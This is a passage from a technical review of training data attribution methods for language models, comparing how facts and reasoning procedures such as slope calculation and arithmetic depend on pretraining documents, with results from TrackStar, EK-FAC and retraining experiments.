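A pool with 300 distractors is a much easier test than a real corpus. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) traced facts through all 365 million passages of English C4, the full pretraining data of a model with 8 billion parameters. (Tyler Chang's group at Google DeepMind wrote this paper. Hoyeon Chang's group measured how quickly models forget facts.) The paper's method, TrackStar, turns each passage and each question into a list of numbers in five steps.

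1. **Gradient.** For a passage, TrackStar computes the gradient of the loss over all its tokens. For a question, it uses only the tokens of the answer. Either way the result has one entry for nearly every weight in the model.
2. **Optimizer correction.** It divides each entry by the typical size of the gradient at that weight, √V, which the optimizer already estimated during training. Otherwise a few weights with very large gradients would dominate every comparison.
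3. **Projection.** It multiplies the list by a random matrix P, which compresses billions of entries to 65,536 while roughly preserving how well two gradients line up. Even so, the index for C4 takes up 87 terabytes.
4. **Hessian approximation.** It rescales the compressed list with R, a table of which entries tend to be large together, which stands in for the Hessian. Chang and colleagues compute R mostly from the test questions. Many of these share a template such as "is located in the following country", and without this adjustment passages that merely resemble the template rank high for all of them.
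5. **Normalisation.** It scales every list to length 1, because long passages with large gradients would otherwise crowd the top of the ranking.

The score is the product of the two finished lists:

$$G(z) = R^{-1/2}\,P\,\frac{\nabla L(z)}{\sqrt{V}}, \qquad I(x, q) = \frac{G(x)}{\lVert G(x)\rVert}\cdot\frac{G(q)}{\lVert G(q)\rVert}$$

Here x is the passage and q is the question with its answer. Each side has a factor of R to the power −1/2, so the product contains R⁻¹ where the original influence formula has H⁻¹. After the last step, normalisation, the score runs from −1 to 1 and measures how well two gradients align. It can therefore rank passages, but it can't measure how many nats a passage contributed or how large the total influence is.

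Normalisation also made the largest difference to accuracy. In a search through 19.6 million sentences, plain gradient products had a mean reciprocal rank of 0.064. Normalising them raised it to 0.266, and the full method reached 0.365.

### Stating a fact and influencing it

Chang and colleagues tested TrackStar on 5,415 facts, searching first the 19.6 million T-REx sentences and then all of C4. They measured retrieval by mean reciprocal rank, which is higher when a document that entails the fact ranks nearer the top. They also estimated each retrieved document's influence by training the finished model for one more step on that document alone and recording how much the probability of the right answer rose. They averaged this gain over the top ten documents for each fact.

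| Method | Rank score, T-REx | Gain, T-REx | Rank score, C4 | Gain, C4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True sources | – | +0.52% | – | – |
| BM25 keyword search | 0.592 | +0.41% | 0.687 | +0.83% |
| Gecko, which compares meanings | 0.620 | +0.31% | 0.636 | +0.54% |
| TRAK | 0.001 | −0.02% | – | – |
| TrackStar | 0.365 | +0.90% | 0.338 | +2.11% |

Keyword search was much better at finding documents that state the fact, but TrackStar's documents raised the probability of the answer more than twice as much. They also raised it more than the sentences that the dataset lists as true sources. Entailment and influence are evidently different properties, and a method that detects one well may detect the other poorly.

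The gain figures measure what a document adds at the end of training, which is not the same as what the model would lose if it had never been trained on that document. Training again on a statement the model has already learned adds little, so true sources may score low. The test also resembles TrackStar's own calculation, since a training step moves the weights along the document's gradient, scaled by the optimizer. TrackStar's lead on influence is therefore partly due to this similarity.

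A small test can be very misleading. When Chang and colleagues tested TRAK, an older gradient method, with 300 distractors per fact, it scored 0.401, close to its previously reported performance. With 19.6 million sentences, it scored 0.001. They attribute most of the failure to the kind of gradient TRAK uses and to its lack of normalisation. TRAK had the same weakness in the small test, but a few hundred distractors may not include any sentences with unusually large gradients. The larger pool has enough of them to fill the top of every list.

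TrackStar's influence rankings placed sentences that entail a fact higher for larger models and later in training. The 8-billion-parameter model is small by current standards and could complete only 32 percent of the T-REx facts, so today's strongest models may rely more on documents that state the facts they know.

### How a document can matter without stating the fact

Some influential passages may help the model guess. The model correctly answered that Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, and TrackStar's top passage was about Alemayehu Mariam, a political scientist in California. The passage doesn't mention Shumye, but it could strengthen the association between an Ethiopian first name and Ethiopian places. Other passages make an answer more likely in general. The model wrongly gave English as the language of *Présent*, and a highly ranked page repeated a notice that an entry was available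 only in various languages, including English.

Partial matches like these were common. For facts whose two names appear together in 100 to 1,000 C4 passages, close to 40 percent of the top ten passages stated the fact, and roughly another 40 percent matched at least part of one of the names. Rarer facts had more partial matches, as one would expect if the model guesses when its training data contains little about the subject. A few passages supported an inference, such as one that placed a Dutch poet's birth in Amsterdam when the question asked for the poet's native language. Others were irrelevant, such as the top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit, which advertised a podcast about comics.

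Entailing passages also became less common among the top results for the most frequent facts, those with 10,000 or more passages. Chang and colleagues attribute this partly to faulty questions and partly to saturation. The model learned early that Munich is in Germany, so by the end of training, passages stating this produce almost no gradient. When the question was where the Munich Symphony Orchestra came from, the top passage was a record listing for an orchestra in Amsterdam.

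Retraining a model without documents like these can test whether it really depends on them. The clearest results come from Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, though they studied grammar and not facts. They trained small models on Wikipedia and, for each of 15 grammatical patterns, found the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the pattern, about 2.5 percent of the corpus. Models retrained without those sentences lost more accuracy than models retrained without a matched random set. This held for all 15 patterns and all five starting models, with a median difference of about 12 percentage points. Removing the best keyword matches reduced accuracy less. So did removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern, in the five cases where there were enough. Non-entailing text therefore does influence models, at least for skills that they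 can build up from related examples.

The evidence for facts supports the same conclusion, but less clearly. In a test on Wikipedia, Sindlinger and colleagues removed every sentence that named both the subject and the answer of any fact learned by a model trained on the full corpus. They also removed sentences that named just one of the two, unless that name was very common. On the 3,221 facts with enough support in the corpus, a model trained on the remaining text still had 17.3 percent accuracy, compared with 20.5 percent for the full model.

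Those averages don't show how many individual answers changed. The full model knew roughly 660 of the facts, and the filtered model failed 261 of them, so it still got roughly 400 right. It must also have gained about 160 others. Sindlinger and colleagues explain such gains by the loss of competing answers. For example, with Warsaw gone from the corpus, the model can choose Prague when asked for the Czech capital. The test was multiple choice, which helps a model that guesses well, and they trained only one model of each kind, so chance differences between training runs may account for some of the losses and gains.

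Sindlinger and colleagues then examined the ten most influential sentences for each of the 261 facts that only the full model knew. Only 19 percent of these sentences named both the subject and the answer, while 66 percent named just one.

*Rewriting History* (2025) compares the two kinds of mention more directly. It edits the training text between two saved versions of a model, a stretch in which the original model learned to answer certain questions. Removing every joint mention of subject and answer still left accuracy 31 to 67 percentage points above that of always giving the most common answer. Removing every mention of the names prevented the learning entirely but changed far more of the text. *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026) also concludes that a model can still see a fact after the sentences that name both subject and answer are deleted.

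Some of the correct answers that survive these filters must still come from documents that entail the fact. A paragraph can name a poet in one sentence and say in the next that "he was born in Florence", which a filter that checks one sentence at a time will miss. Much of the rest is probably guessing, since the benchmarks ask for countries, languages and capitals, which can often be guessed from names. Exact dates and quantities are harder to guess, so they may depend more on entailing documents than these experiments suggest.

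### When many documents teach the same thing

Real corpora differ in several ways at once, which makes it hard to tell why a tracing method fails. The Controlled Attribution Benchmark, which Yu and colleagues built for their tests with invented facts, changes one thing at a time. It uses Qwen3.5-4B, an open model, and 1 to 50 documents for each item the model has to learn. In one task, the model learns from tutorials, reference pages, test files and other documents that a made-up function always returns a certain value. In the other, it learns a rule for sorting objects. For example, a depot might send luggage to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise, whatever its other properties. Questions about a rule use a new noun and a combination of properties that no document contains, so the model has to apply the rule to a new case.

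The benchmark measures recall. If 50 documents teach an item, recall is the share of those 50 that the method places in its top 50. A random ranking would score 0.02 however many documents there are. The table gives Yu and colleagues' results for four methods, before and after two corrections.

| Method | Functions, 1 document each | Functions, 50 each | Functions, 50 each, corrected | Rules, 50 each | Rules, 50 each, corrected |
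|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 0.88 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| EK-FAC | 0.70 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| TrackStar | 0.22 | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 0.46 |
| BM25 keyword search | 1.00 | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | – |

TRAK's recall collapsed as the number of documents grew, and recall also fell substantially for EK-FAC, the influence method that Grosse and colleagues applied to large models. Most of the other gradient methods had poor recall from the start, so it could not fall much further. On the rules, no standard gradient method exceeded 0.32 with any number of documents. Keyword search found every rule document, but only because each rule's documents share its distinctive property words with the question. The documents behind real procedures may not share such distinctive words with the question.

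Adding distractors was just as harmful. These single lines, which copied the question's wording but described a different function, drove TRAK's recall to nearly zero and cut EK-FAC's average from 0.59 to 0.06.

Yu and colleagues traced much of the failure to two routine choices. The first is the loss. If p is the probability that the model gives to the correct token, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss is

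$$\nabla L_{\text{usual}} = (1 - p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). The two gradients point in the same direction, but the usual one shrinks as the model becomes confident. At a probability of 0.5 it keeps half the signal, and at 0.99 only a hundredth. Switching to the log-odds loss removes the factor 1 − p.

The other correction changes how a method combines token scores into a document score. Methods usually average over the whole document, although only a few of its 240 or so tokens express the fact. Yu and colleagues averaged only the ten highest-scoring tokens.

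The two changes work best together. In a test with 50 documents per function plus distractors, a basic gradient method had a recall of 0.01 with neither change, 0.30 with the top ten tokens alone, 0.35 with the new loss alone, and 1.00 with both. Across all the tasks, combining the changes raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points for the six methods that could use both. TRAK in its usual form has no token scores, so it could use only the new loss, and its recall stayed at 0.07.

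Rules were still difficult for corrected EK-FAC, which had a recall of 0.87 with five documents per rule but only 0.41 with fifty. Some of that decline may reflect a real change in the model. Yu and colleagues kept the number of training steps fixed, so a model with one document per item trained on it 200 times, while a model with fifty trained on each of them four times. Each document therefore had less chance to influence the model. But the reduced repetition can't explain the original failure on functions, because the corrected methods found nearly all fifty documents using the same trained models.

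The new loss also helped when they returned to the real facts used by Akyürek and colleagues. They took 50 facts that a small mT5 model had learned in fine-tuning. For each method, they removed the 11,522 documents it ranked highest and fine-tuned the model again from the start. They chose that number to match the number of labelled sources for the 50 facts.

| Examples removed | Share of the labelled sources removed | Drop in accuracy on the 50 facts |
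|---|---|---|
| All labelled sources | 100% | 9 points |
| BM25's choice | 76% | 15 points |
| TRAK's choice, standard | 13% | 8 points |
| TRAK's choice, new loss | 24% | 40 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, standard | 17% | 30 points |
| EK-FAC's choice, both corrections | 28% | 46 points |

Deleting every labelled source barely hurt the model, while deleting a different set that contained about a quarter of them cut its accuracy by almost half. Facts may still depend on the documents that state them, because mT5 had already read all of Wikipedia in pretraining and nobody removed those copies. Fine-tuning may only have helped the model recall what it had partly learned, and documents that teach how to answer a type of question would do that well. Consistent with this explanation, removing the documents that EK-FAC chose under the new loss also lowered accuracy by about 15 points on other facts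 of the same types, such as other birthplaces, but changed accuracy on unrelated types by at most 4 points.

A developer compiling a forget set will get different lists from text search and influence methods. Text search finds most of the documents that state a fact, but after those documents are removed, the model may still answer from copies elsewhere or by guessing. Removing the documents that a good influence method finds does more damage to the model's recall, but some of that damage is to facts the developer wanted to keep.

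### Noise that looks like diffuse dependence

Tracing works worst when many documents support the same thing, which is also what defines diffuse dependence. A ranking in which no document stands out could mean that the model draws a little from each of thousands of documents, or that the method failed to pick out the ones that matter.

An example with invented numbers shows how easily the second case can arise. Suppose a corpus has a million documents, and each influence score has a random error of about 0.01 nats. About 1,350 irrelevant documents will then score above 0.03 by chance. Ten documents that contribute 0.5 nats each will still be easy to find, because their scores are much larger than the errors. But if the same total of 5 nats comes from a thousand documents, each contributes only 0.005 nats, which is too little to distinguish from error. The shrinking gradient makes these documents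 even harder to find, since facts with a thousand sources are usually the ones to which the model gives the highest probability.

Yu and colleagues invented each sorting rule, so the model could have learned it only from that rule's documents, of which there were never more than fifty. Deleting those documents would have removed the rule entirely. Yet the standard methods scattered most of them through the ranking, so an investigator with only the influence scores might have concluded that the model learned the rule a little at a time from the whole corpus.

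*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for toxic language, from an experiment by Coalson and colleagues. Removing the 10 percent of documents with the highest influence scores cut a small model's toxicity by at most 10 percent. Removing half the corpus cut it by only a third and made the model noticeably worse at ordinary text. The document scores had mixed toxic passages with common function words and stray tokens in harmless text. When Coalson and colleagues instead penalised dense clusters of high-scoring tokens, about 2 percent of all tokens, toxicity fell by a factor of 4 to 10, so the behaviour that had looked diffuse was spread over many documents but confined to a small part of their text.

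Other recent tests suggest that the error in individual scores is often large. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested methods that follow a document's effect through each later step of training. They compared the predicted effects with the results of dropping an example from one step and retraining. For a fine-tuned Llama model with 1 billion parameters, the rank correlation between prediction and result was only 0.16 to 0.33, depending on the learning rate. Much of the error came from assuming a simpler optimizer than the one used in training. Modelling the real one raised the correlation to between 0.28 and 0.67.

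In their experiments on small image classifiers, scores were also less accurate for examples that were followed by more training steps. If the same holds in pretraining, which has far more steps than any of these tests, scores for documents from early in training would be the least reliable.

The answer can also depend on the method used. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that any single family of methods may give an incomplete view of influence, and that someone acting in bad faith could pick the method that supports a preferred claim. For example, a model's developer might want to show that a contested document had little influence.

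Dependence can really be diffuse, since each document matters less when others repeat it. But low, even scores can result either from this redundancy or from a method that fails to detect repeated support. This is especially a problem when comparing facts with procedures, because a common procedure usually has far more documents behind it than an obscure fact does. A method that misses repeated support would make procedures look more diffuse than facts even if both depended on their own documents to the same degree. Retraining without the suspected documents as a group can separate the two explanations, because it directly measures the effect of removing them, even if no single document stands out.

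## Do models draw on different documents when they reason than when they recall facts?

Grosse and colleagues provided early evidence on this question in 2023 by computing influence scores for much larger language models than anyone had before. They studied four models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters and traced answers that included factual sentences, solutions to mathematics problems, computer code and role-play. For most answers, the highest scores followed a power law, with a few passages scoring far above the rest and a very long tail of slowly falling scores. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1 percent of passages held 12 to 52 percent of the positive influence, depending on the answer.

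Even so, no single passage came close to accounting for an answer. In the eight sets of scores that Grosse and colleagues plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1, although the answers contained much more than 1 nat of information. They conclude that the model learned these answers from many passages together. Even the top 1 percent of a scan of five million passages contains 50,000 of them.

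The kind of passage that most influenced an answer changed with the size of the model. One question asked how many clips Natalia sold altogether if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. For the smallest model, a highly ranked passage came from a lawsuit about the clips that hold up an elevator. For the largest, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem and the next worked out an average number of friends. Another task was to complete a search algorithm whose variables had been renamed A, B, C and D. The smallest model's passages tended to repeat those letters, while the largest model's included the same algorithm in another programming language. As the models grew, English passages also began to influence answers to Korean and Turkish versions of a question.

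Simple facts showed less of this change. For the statement that the Consumer Price Index is often used to measure inflation, highly ranked passages mentioned the index in both the smallest and the largest model. Grosse and colleagues report that the top 100 passages for simple factual questions often contained the necessary information at every model size. But a passage had much influence only if the words related to the question came before the words related to the answer. Some documents that entail a fact may therefore do little to help a model state it.

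### Comparing the two kinds of question

Ruis and colleagues used the same method to compare facts with procedures directly. They studied two versions of Cohere's Command R, with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters, trained on the same data. Each model answered 40 factual questions, chosen so that it got half of them wrong, and 40 reasoning questions, for which it wrote out its steps. Both models got the same 20 reasoning questions about the slope of a line through two points. The other 20 were two-step sums for the smaller model and linear equations for the larger one. The researchers picked types of reasoning problem that the model solved at least 80 percent of the time.

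They also wrote 20 control questions per model that resemble the others but need neither recall nor reasoning. One states that a line has a slope of −22 and then asks for the slope.

For every question, Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pretraining passages of 512 tokens each, or about 2.5 billion tokens, sampled evenly from the whole course of training. Scoring the full corpus for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model. They used EK-FAC, as Grosse and colleagues had, and reported each score per nat of the answer:

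$$\text{score per nat} = \frac{I(x)}{-\ln p(\text{answer})}$$

I(x) is the influence of document x on the log-probability of the answer, and p is the probability the model gives the whole answer. For example, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,000 contains about 6.9 nats of information, because −ln(0.001) ≈ 6.9. If a document raises the log-probability of that answer by 0.069, its score is 0.069 / 6.9, or 0.01 per nat.

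The score covers every token of the answer. In a worked solution, many of those tokens only introduce the next step or repeat the question, so a document can score well by teaching the model how people write solutions.

In a web article about the work, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) write that Ruis had expected the models to retrieve answers they had already seen, even for simple arithmetic. The results led her to conclude the opposite.

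### Documents that help with a whole type of problem

If a model has learned a general method for finding slopes, the documents that help with one slope question should help with the others. Ruis and colleagues tested this by correlating the 5 million scores for each question with those for every other question. In the 7-billion-parameter model, the correlation averaged 0.32 between two slope questions and 0.06 between two factual questions. In the larger model, the average for factual questions was 0.03.

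Shared wording could produce some of this correlation. To check, the researchers found each question type's highest correlation with questions of any other type, including the controls, and counted how many pairs of questions within the type had a higher correlation.

| Type of question | Model | Pairs above the highest outside correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes | 35B | 138 of 190 |
| Slopes | 7B | 120 of 190 |
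| Two-step sums | 7B | 84 of 190 |
| Linear equations | 35B | 34 of 190 |
| Facts | 7B | 5 of 780 |
| Facts | 35B | 0 of 780 |

The slope results are hard to explain by wording alone. The control question about a slope of −22 had an average correlation of only 0.05 with the real slope questions. But layout does contribute. Two slope solutions with different numbers and identical steps had a correlation of 0.89, while two with the same answer but different layouts had a correlation of 0.55. Two controls that involve no calculation, one about children on a bus and one about marbles in a jar, had a correlation of 0.38. For linear equations, Ruis and colleagues conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation, and they note that the model also solved these less reliably.

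Questions within the same task shared helpful documents, but documents that helped with slopes did not generally help with linear equations, even though both are school algebra. The evidence therefore points to several narrow procedures, each supported by its own documents, rather than one general ability to reason.

Passages that show how to calculate a slope, either in code or as a formula, appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model and for all 20 in the larger one. One was a JavaScript function that returns the equation of a line, and another was a multiple-choice question whose correct option is the slope formula. Although the questions shared no numbers, the same documents recurred across them. The 51 appearances in the larger model came from only eight documents, and the 38 in the smaller model came from 18.

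Those eight documents come from a sample, and if the full corpus were a thousand times larger, it would contain something like 8,000 similar documents. Many passages ranked below them only contain similar arithmetic. The eight documents are therefore not a forget set for finding slopes, although a developer could recognise the most explicit documents by their content.

A list of influential documents may also apply to only one model. For the 36 questions that both models answered, the two models' influence scores for the same passages had an average correlation of 0.02. Even for the question about the capital of Belgium, which both answered identically, the correlation was only 0.19. Ruis and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the larger model learns different things from the same text. Noise in the scores would also lower the correlation, and the study doesn't separate the two causes.

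### Smaller influences and missing answers

Individual documents usually mattered less for reasoning than for recalling facts. When Ruis and colleagues added up the scores from the top of each ranking downward, the total per nat was lower for most reasoning questions than for most factual ones, however far down they went. The totals also varied much more between factual questions. The researchers infer that a fact depends on more specific and less common documents, so whether the sample contains them is a matter of chance. Both differences were larger in the 35-billion-parameter model.

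The control questions also had larger and more variable influences than the reasoning questions, even though a model can answer them by copying from the prompt. Large influences are therefore not a reliable sign that a model is retrieving a stored fact. Small influences do seem to be particular to reasoning, but this may be partly because the method covers only the network's feed-forward layers and treats the attention layers, which move information between tokens, as fixed. Ruis and colleagues cite work that places some forms of reasoning in the attention layers. If pretraining documents teach reasoning partly through those layers, the scores leave out that part of their influence.

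The clearest difference was in whether the most influential documents contained the answers. For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01 percent, for the answer using keywords and a larger Cohere model, then checked the matches by hand.

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
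|---|---|---|
| 7B | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35B | 30% | 0% |

For reasoning questions, an answer counted as present even if its steps came from separate documents, for example one containing 7 − 4 = 3 and another containing 3 × 7 = 21. The factual figure was lower for the larger model, probably because it was asked more obscure questions, such as when the Beinecke Library opened. Some factual answers appeared in documents in other languages, including Spanish and Portuguese.

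An answer can't be influential if it isn't in the sample, so the researchers also searched a random part of the 5 million passages. Outside the top 500, they found answers to individual steps for 13 of the 20 two-step sums. They found only three such steps for slopes and linear equations. The result is therefore good evidence that the smaller model does not retrieve its sums from memory, but much weaker evidence for slopes and equations, because there were few answers to retrieve.

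The sources of the documents differed too. Material from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that covers programming and mathematics, was 50 times as common in the smaller model's top 50 documents for reasoning as in the training data, and 62 times as common in the larger model's. Wikipedia was five to six times as common in the top documents for facts as in the training data. Between positions 5,000 and 50,000 in the rankings, other code was about twice as common as expected for reasoning and half as common as expected for facts.

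Code was also very common among the documents that made the reasoning answers less likely, and code and StackExchange were common among the top-ranked documents for the reasoning controls. Some of the influence of code and StackExchange must therefore come from something other than the procedure, perhaps the step-by-step format. A dataset of mathematics and trivia was strongly overrepresented for both facts and reasoning, so the two kinds of answer don't depend on entirely separate sources.

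### The result that points the other way

In the 35-billion-parameter model, the most influential documents held a larger share of the total influence for reasoning than for facts. If facts depend on a few documents and procedures on many, that share should be larger for facts.

To measure this, Ruis and colleagues fitted a power law to the 500 highest scores for each question:

$$s(r) \approx C\,r^{-b}$$

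Here s(r) is the score of the document at rank r, C sets the overall size of the scores, and b measures how quickly they fall. A larger b means the top documents stand out more from those below.

| Answers | Average b, reasoning | Average b, facts |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| 7B, incorrect | 0.33 | 0.34 |
| 35B, correct | 0.36 | 0.32 |
| 35B, incorrect | 0.38 | 0.34 |

The top document scores about 9.4 times as much as the 500th when b is 0.36, and about 7.3 times as much when b is 0.32. The difference is modest, but it was statistically significant at the 5 percent level for the larger model's correct answers. A separate calculation of the share of all positive influence held by each part of the ranking gave the same result for this model. For the smaller model, the difference disappeared when the researchers combined correct and incorrect answers.

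Noise may be partly responsible. The question with the steepest curve asked for a slope, but its most influential document was a page about a lunar eclipse seen from an island in Kiribati in 1946. Ruis and colleagues saw irrelevant documents more often in the larger model's rankings, but they doubt that noise explains the result, since noise should affect factual questions too. However, genuine scores are lower for reasoning, so the same amount of noise could distort those rankings more.

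If the result is real, it is compatible with the finding that single documents matter less for reasoning, because a larger share of a smaller total can be a smaller amount. Suppose the documents behind a fact contribute 10 units of influence in total and those behind a procedure contribute 4. If the top documents hold 20 percent of the fact's total and 25 percent of the procedure's, removing them takes 2 units from the fact and 1 from the procedure. A developer who can remove only a fixed number of documents would therefore do more damage to the fact. But one who wants to remove most of the influence behind an ability might need to remove fewer documents for the procedure.

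Ruis and colleagues checked that their scores could identify important examples in fine-tuning, but they did not retrain the Command R models with pretraining documents removed. For the check, they fine-tuned a different 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 examples from DROP, a reading test that often requires counting or subtraction. Its accuracy was 38 percent when they retrained it without the 2,000 most influential examples, compared with 57 percent without 2,000 random ones. On RACE, a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy was 74 percent without the 2,500 most influential of 10,000 examples and 81 percent without 2,500 random ones. These results support the method, but a quarter of the data is not a small set, and neither test separates facts from procedures.

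The study therefore supports the contrast in two of the five meanings of concentration, contradicts it in one, and leaves two open.

| Meaning of "concentrated" | Are facts more concentrated than reasoning? |
|---|---|
| Few documents state the content | Unknown, since nobody counted them across the full corpus |
| Single documents have a large influence | Yes on average, especially in the larger model |
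| The top documents hold most of the influence | No in the larger model, and no clear difference in the smaller |
| Different questions draw on different documents | Yes compared with slopes and sums, but only weakly compared with linear equations |
| Removing a small set would destroy the ability | Untested |

### Repetition, or a gap in the sample?

Ruis and colleagues suggest that influence may be more spread out across documents for facts because a model has to see a fact many times to memorise it. A model might need fewer examples to learn a general method, since each example teaches something that applies to all the others. The point about facts fits the evidence that recall rises with the number of times a fact appears in training.

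Their own data support the explanation only weakly. They point out that factual answers often appeared several times among the top 500 documents, but the average was less than one and a half appearances per question, with 30 over 22 questions for the smaller model and 15 over 12 for the larger. The explanation also implies that obscure facts, which have fewer copies, should have steeper curves than common ones. The larger model's questions were more obscure, yet their curves were, if anything, slightly flatter. This is only a rough test, because the models differ in other ways too.

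The sampling could produce the same pattern. Suppose 50 passages in the corpus state an obscure fact and the sample contains one passage in every thousand. The sample then has a 95 percent chance of containing none of them. The ranking would consist of background documents with similar, modest scores, and the fact would appear to depend weakly on many documents. Sampling wouldn't change the steepness of a perfect power law, but it could hide a few documents with scores well above the curve. Documents that teach a common procedure are numerous enough to appear in the sample. If sampling did hide the documents that state the facts, influence on the larger model's facts would be more concentrated than it looks. Scoring the documents known to state each fact along with the sample would test this.

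Ruis and colleagues consider a different version of the sampling problem, one that would overturn their main conclusion. Perhaps the models answer reasoning questions from rare documents that contain the very steps they need, and a sample of 2.5 billion tokens missed them all. They give three reasons to think this unlikely:

- The most influential documents they found are clearly relevant, and many answers to reasoning steps are in the sample without being influential.
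- The scores correlate strongly between questions of the same type.
- The control questions, which look similar but need no reasoning, do not produce the same results.

The first reason is strong for two-step sums, where the researchers found stored answers to steps in 13 of 20 cases and the model apparently made little use of them. It is much weaker for slopes and equations, where they found only three. The correlations show that the model learns something general from the documents in the sample, but they can't rule out that each question also has a few decisive documents outside it. The controls rule out superficial similarity as the main cause of the slope correlations, but they don't address documents missing from the sample.

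Ruis and colleagues add that a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers. Earlier work by Grosse and colleagues also gives some evidence that the sample is large enough. They estimated that, for most of their questions, scanning about 5 million random passages would find at least ten as influential as the top ten found by keyword filtering. Models therefore seem unlikely to rely on retrieval from rare documents for simple arithmetic, but the case against it is less direct for slopes and equations.

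Ruis and colleagues also scored only pretraining documents, even though the answers came from models fine-tuned to follow instructions. If the fine-tuning examples taught the models how to set out a solution, pretraining documents would appear less influential on reasoning than they would in models without that fine-tuning.

### Later studies of reasoning and rules

Kou, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?*, applied influence functions to fine-tuning, which comes after pretraining. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of mathematics and programming examples and scored each example by its influence on correct answers in both subjects. Examples from the same subject scored highest, but many from the other subject also helped. For programming, the most useful mathematics examples were the harder problems and those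 written with symbols such as x.

They tested a similar finding on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model by replacing easy mathematics problems in its training examples with harder ones, and hard programming tasks with easier ones. Accuracy on the 2024 AIME, a high-school mathematics competition, rose from 10 to 20 percent, though this is only three more correct answers on 30 problems. Accuracy on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, rose from 33.8 to 35.3 percent.

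Kou and colleagues found that examples from one subject can help with another, whereas Ruis and colleagues found narrower procedures. If mathematics examples also teach programming, filtering out programming documents would leave some of the training that supports programming. But fine-tuning mostly builds on abilities a model already has, so these scores may show which examples draw out an ability rather than which documents created it. Kou and colleagues didn't include factual questions, so their study extends the work on procedures but doesn't compare procedures with facts.

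*MobileLLM-R1* (2025) reports a cruder test that actually removes data from pretraining. Each small model was trained without one of the available datasets, then scored on how well it predicted text that tests code, mathematics and general knowledge. Leaving out Wikipedia harmed factual knowledge but made little difference to mathematics or code, which is consistent with the sources that Ruis and colleagues found. Leaving out FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational web pages, harmed all three the most. So the two kinds of ability have partly different sources, but both depend heavily on the same broad web text. Because the experiment removed whole datasets, it can't show whether removing fewer documents would have had the same effect.

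Such tests matter because influence scores can be poor predictors of what happens when data is removed or reweighted, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) notes in a review of recent work. The closest equivalent for a rule-like ability is Dai and colleagues' study of grammar, in which retraining without the 60,000 most influential indirect sentences harmed performance on every pattern they tested.

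That study also found that removing a pattern's own sentences lowered accuracy on it by a median of 11.4 percentage points, while removing another pattern's sentences lowered it by only 0.3. The average loss from removing another pattern's sentences was 2.2 points when the two patterns belonged to the same grammatical category, such as two kinds of agreement, and 0.4 when they didn't. Many documents can therefore support one procedure without supporting others equally, which the correlations suggested for slopes and retraining confirms for grammar. The sentences that support a pattern have no common subject. They tend to share parts of a grammatical structure, and they have only slightly more vocabulary in common with the test questions than random sentences do, so a filter based on topic would miss them.

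Sindlinger and colleagues compared grammar with facts using the same method, and their results do not fit the simple contrast. They removed every sentence their filters could find that contained a given grammatical pattern, then trained new models on the rest. In models trained on 1.3 billion tokens or more, accuracy fell to chance or below for three of the four patterns. It did not fall that far for the fourth, sentences such as "There are few cars", which was easy to learn and may have partly escaped the filter. For one pattern, words such as "anymore" that normally need a negative, accuracy fell from 86 to 54 percent, where guessing gives 50. Removing the sentences that supported facts lowered accuracy by only 3 to 4 points.

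Influence scores were also worse at finding the sentences behind facts than those behind most grammatical patterns. With the best method, up to 86 percent of the top ten sentences contained the pattern in "There are few cars". The figure was up to 51 percent for two other patterns, 30 percent for reflexives such as "himself", and at most 35 percent for facts.

So in these small models, the rules depended on an identifiable set of sentences more than the facts did, though those sets were not small. The researchers chose patterns that depend on particular words or rare sentence types, so the evidence was unusually easy to filter out. With facts, a model can still answer correctly after filtering because of an indirect mention or a lucky guess. Whether a procedure can be removed may depend less on how many documents teach it than on whether they share a feature that a filter can detect.

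## Does other evidence show the same contrast between facts and procedures?

Influence scores are poor at detecting support that is spread over many documents, so a contrast that appears only in those scores might come from the way they are measured. Researchers have also compared models' answers with counts of words and phrases in the corpus, changed the mixture of text and code, varied the size of the model, and deleted parts of the weights. These methods can show whether facts depend on particular text more than procedures do, although none of them measures how many documents an ability depends on.

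Arithmetic is the hardest case to classify as fact or procedure. Most people have memorised that 7 × 8 is 56, but they work out 47 × 86 with a procedure that uses memorised products like that one. A language model might do the same, or it might have memorised the answer to 47 × 86 as well.

### Common numbers and rare numbers

Early evidence suggested that models were much better at arithmetic with some numbers than with others. In *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) tested GPT-J-6B, an open model with 6 billion parameters, on questions such as "What is 24 times 18?" They also counted how often each number appears in the Pile, the model's 800-gigabyte training corpus. GPT-J-6B's accuracy with 23 and with 24 differed by more than 20 percentage points, although a model that has learned to multiply should do about as well with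 either number.

They measured the effect as a performance gap:

$$\Delta = \text{Acc}(\text{most frequent 10\%}) - \text{Acc}(\text{least frequent 10\%})$$

Acc is the model's average accuracy. For multiplication and addition, frequency is how often the first number in the question appears. For unit conversions, it is how often the number appears near the unit. The table's results are for prompts with 16 solved examples.

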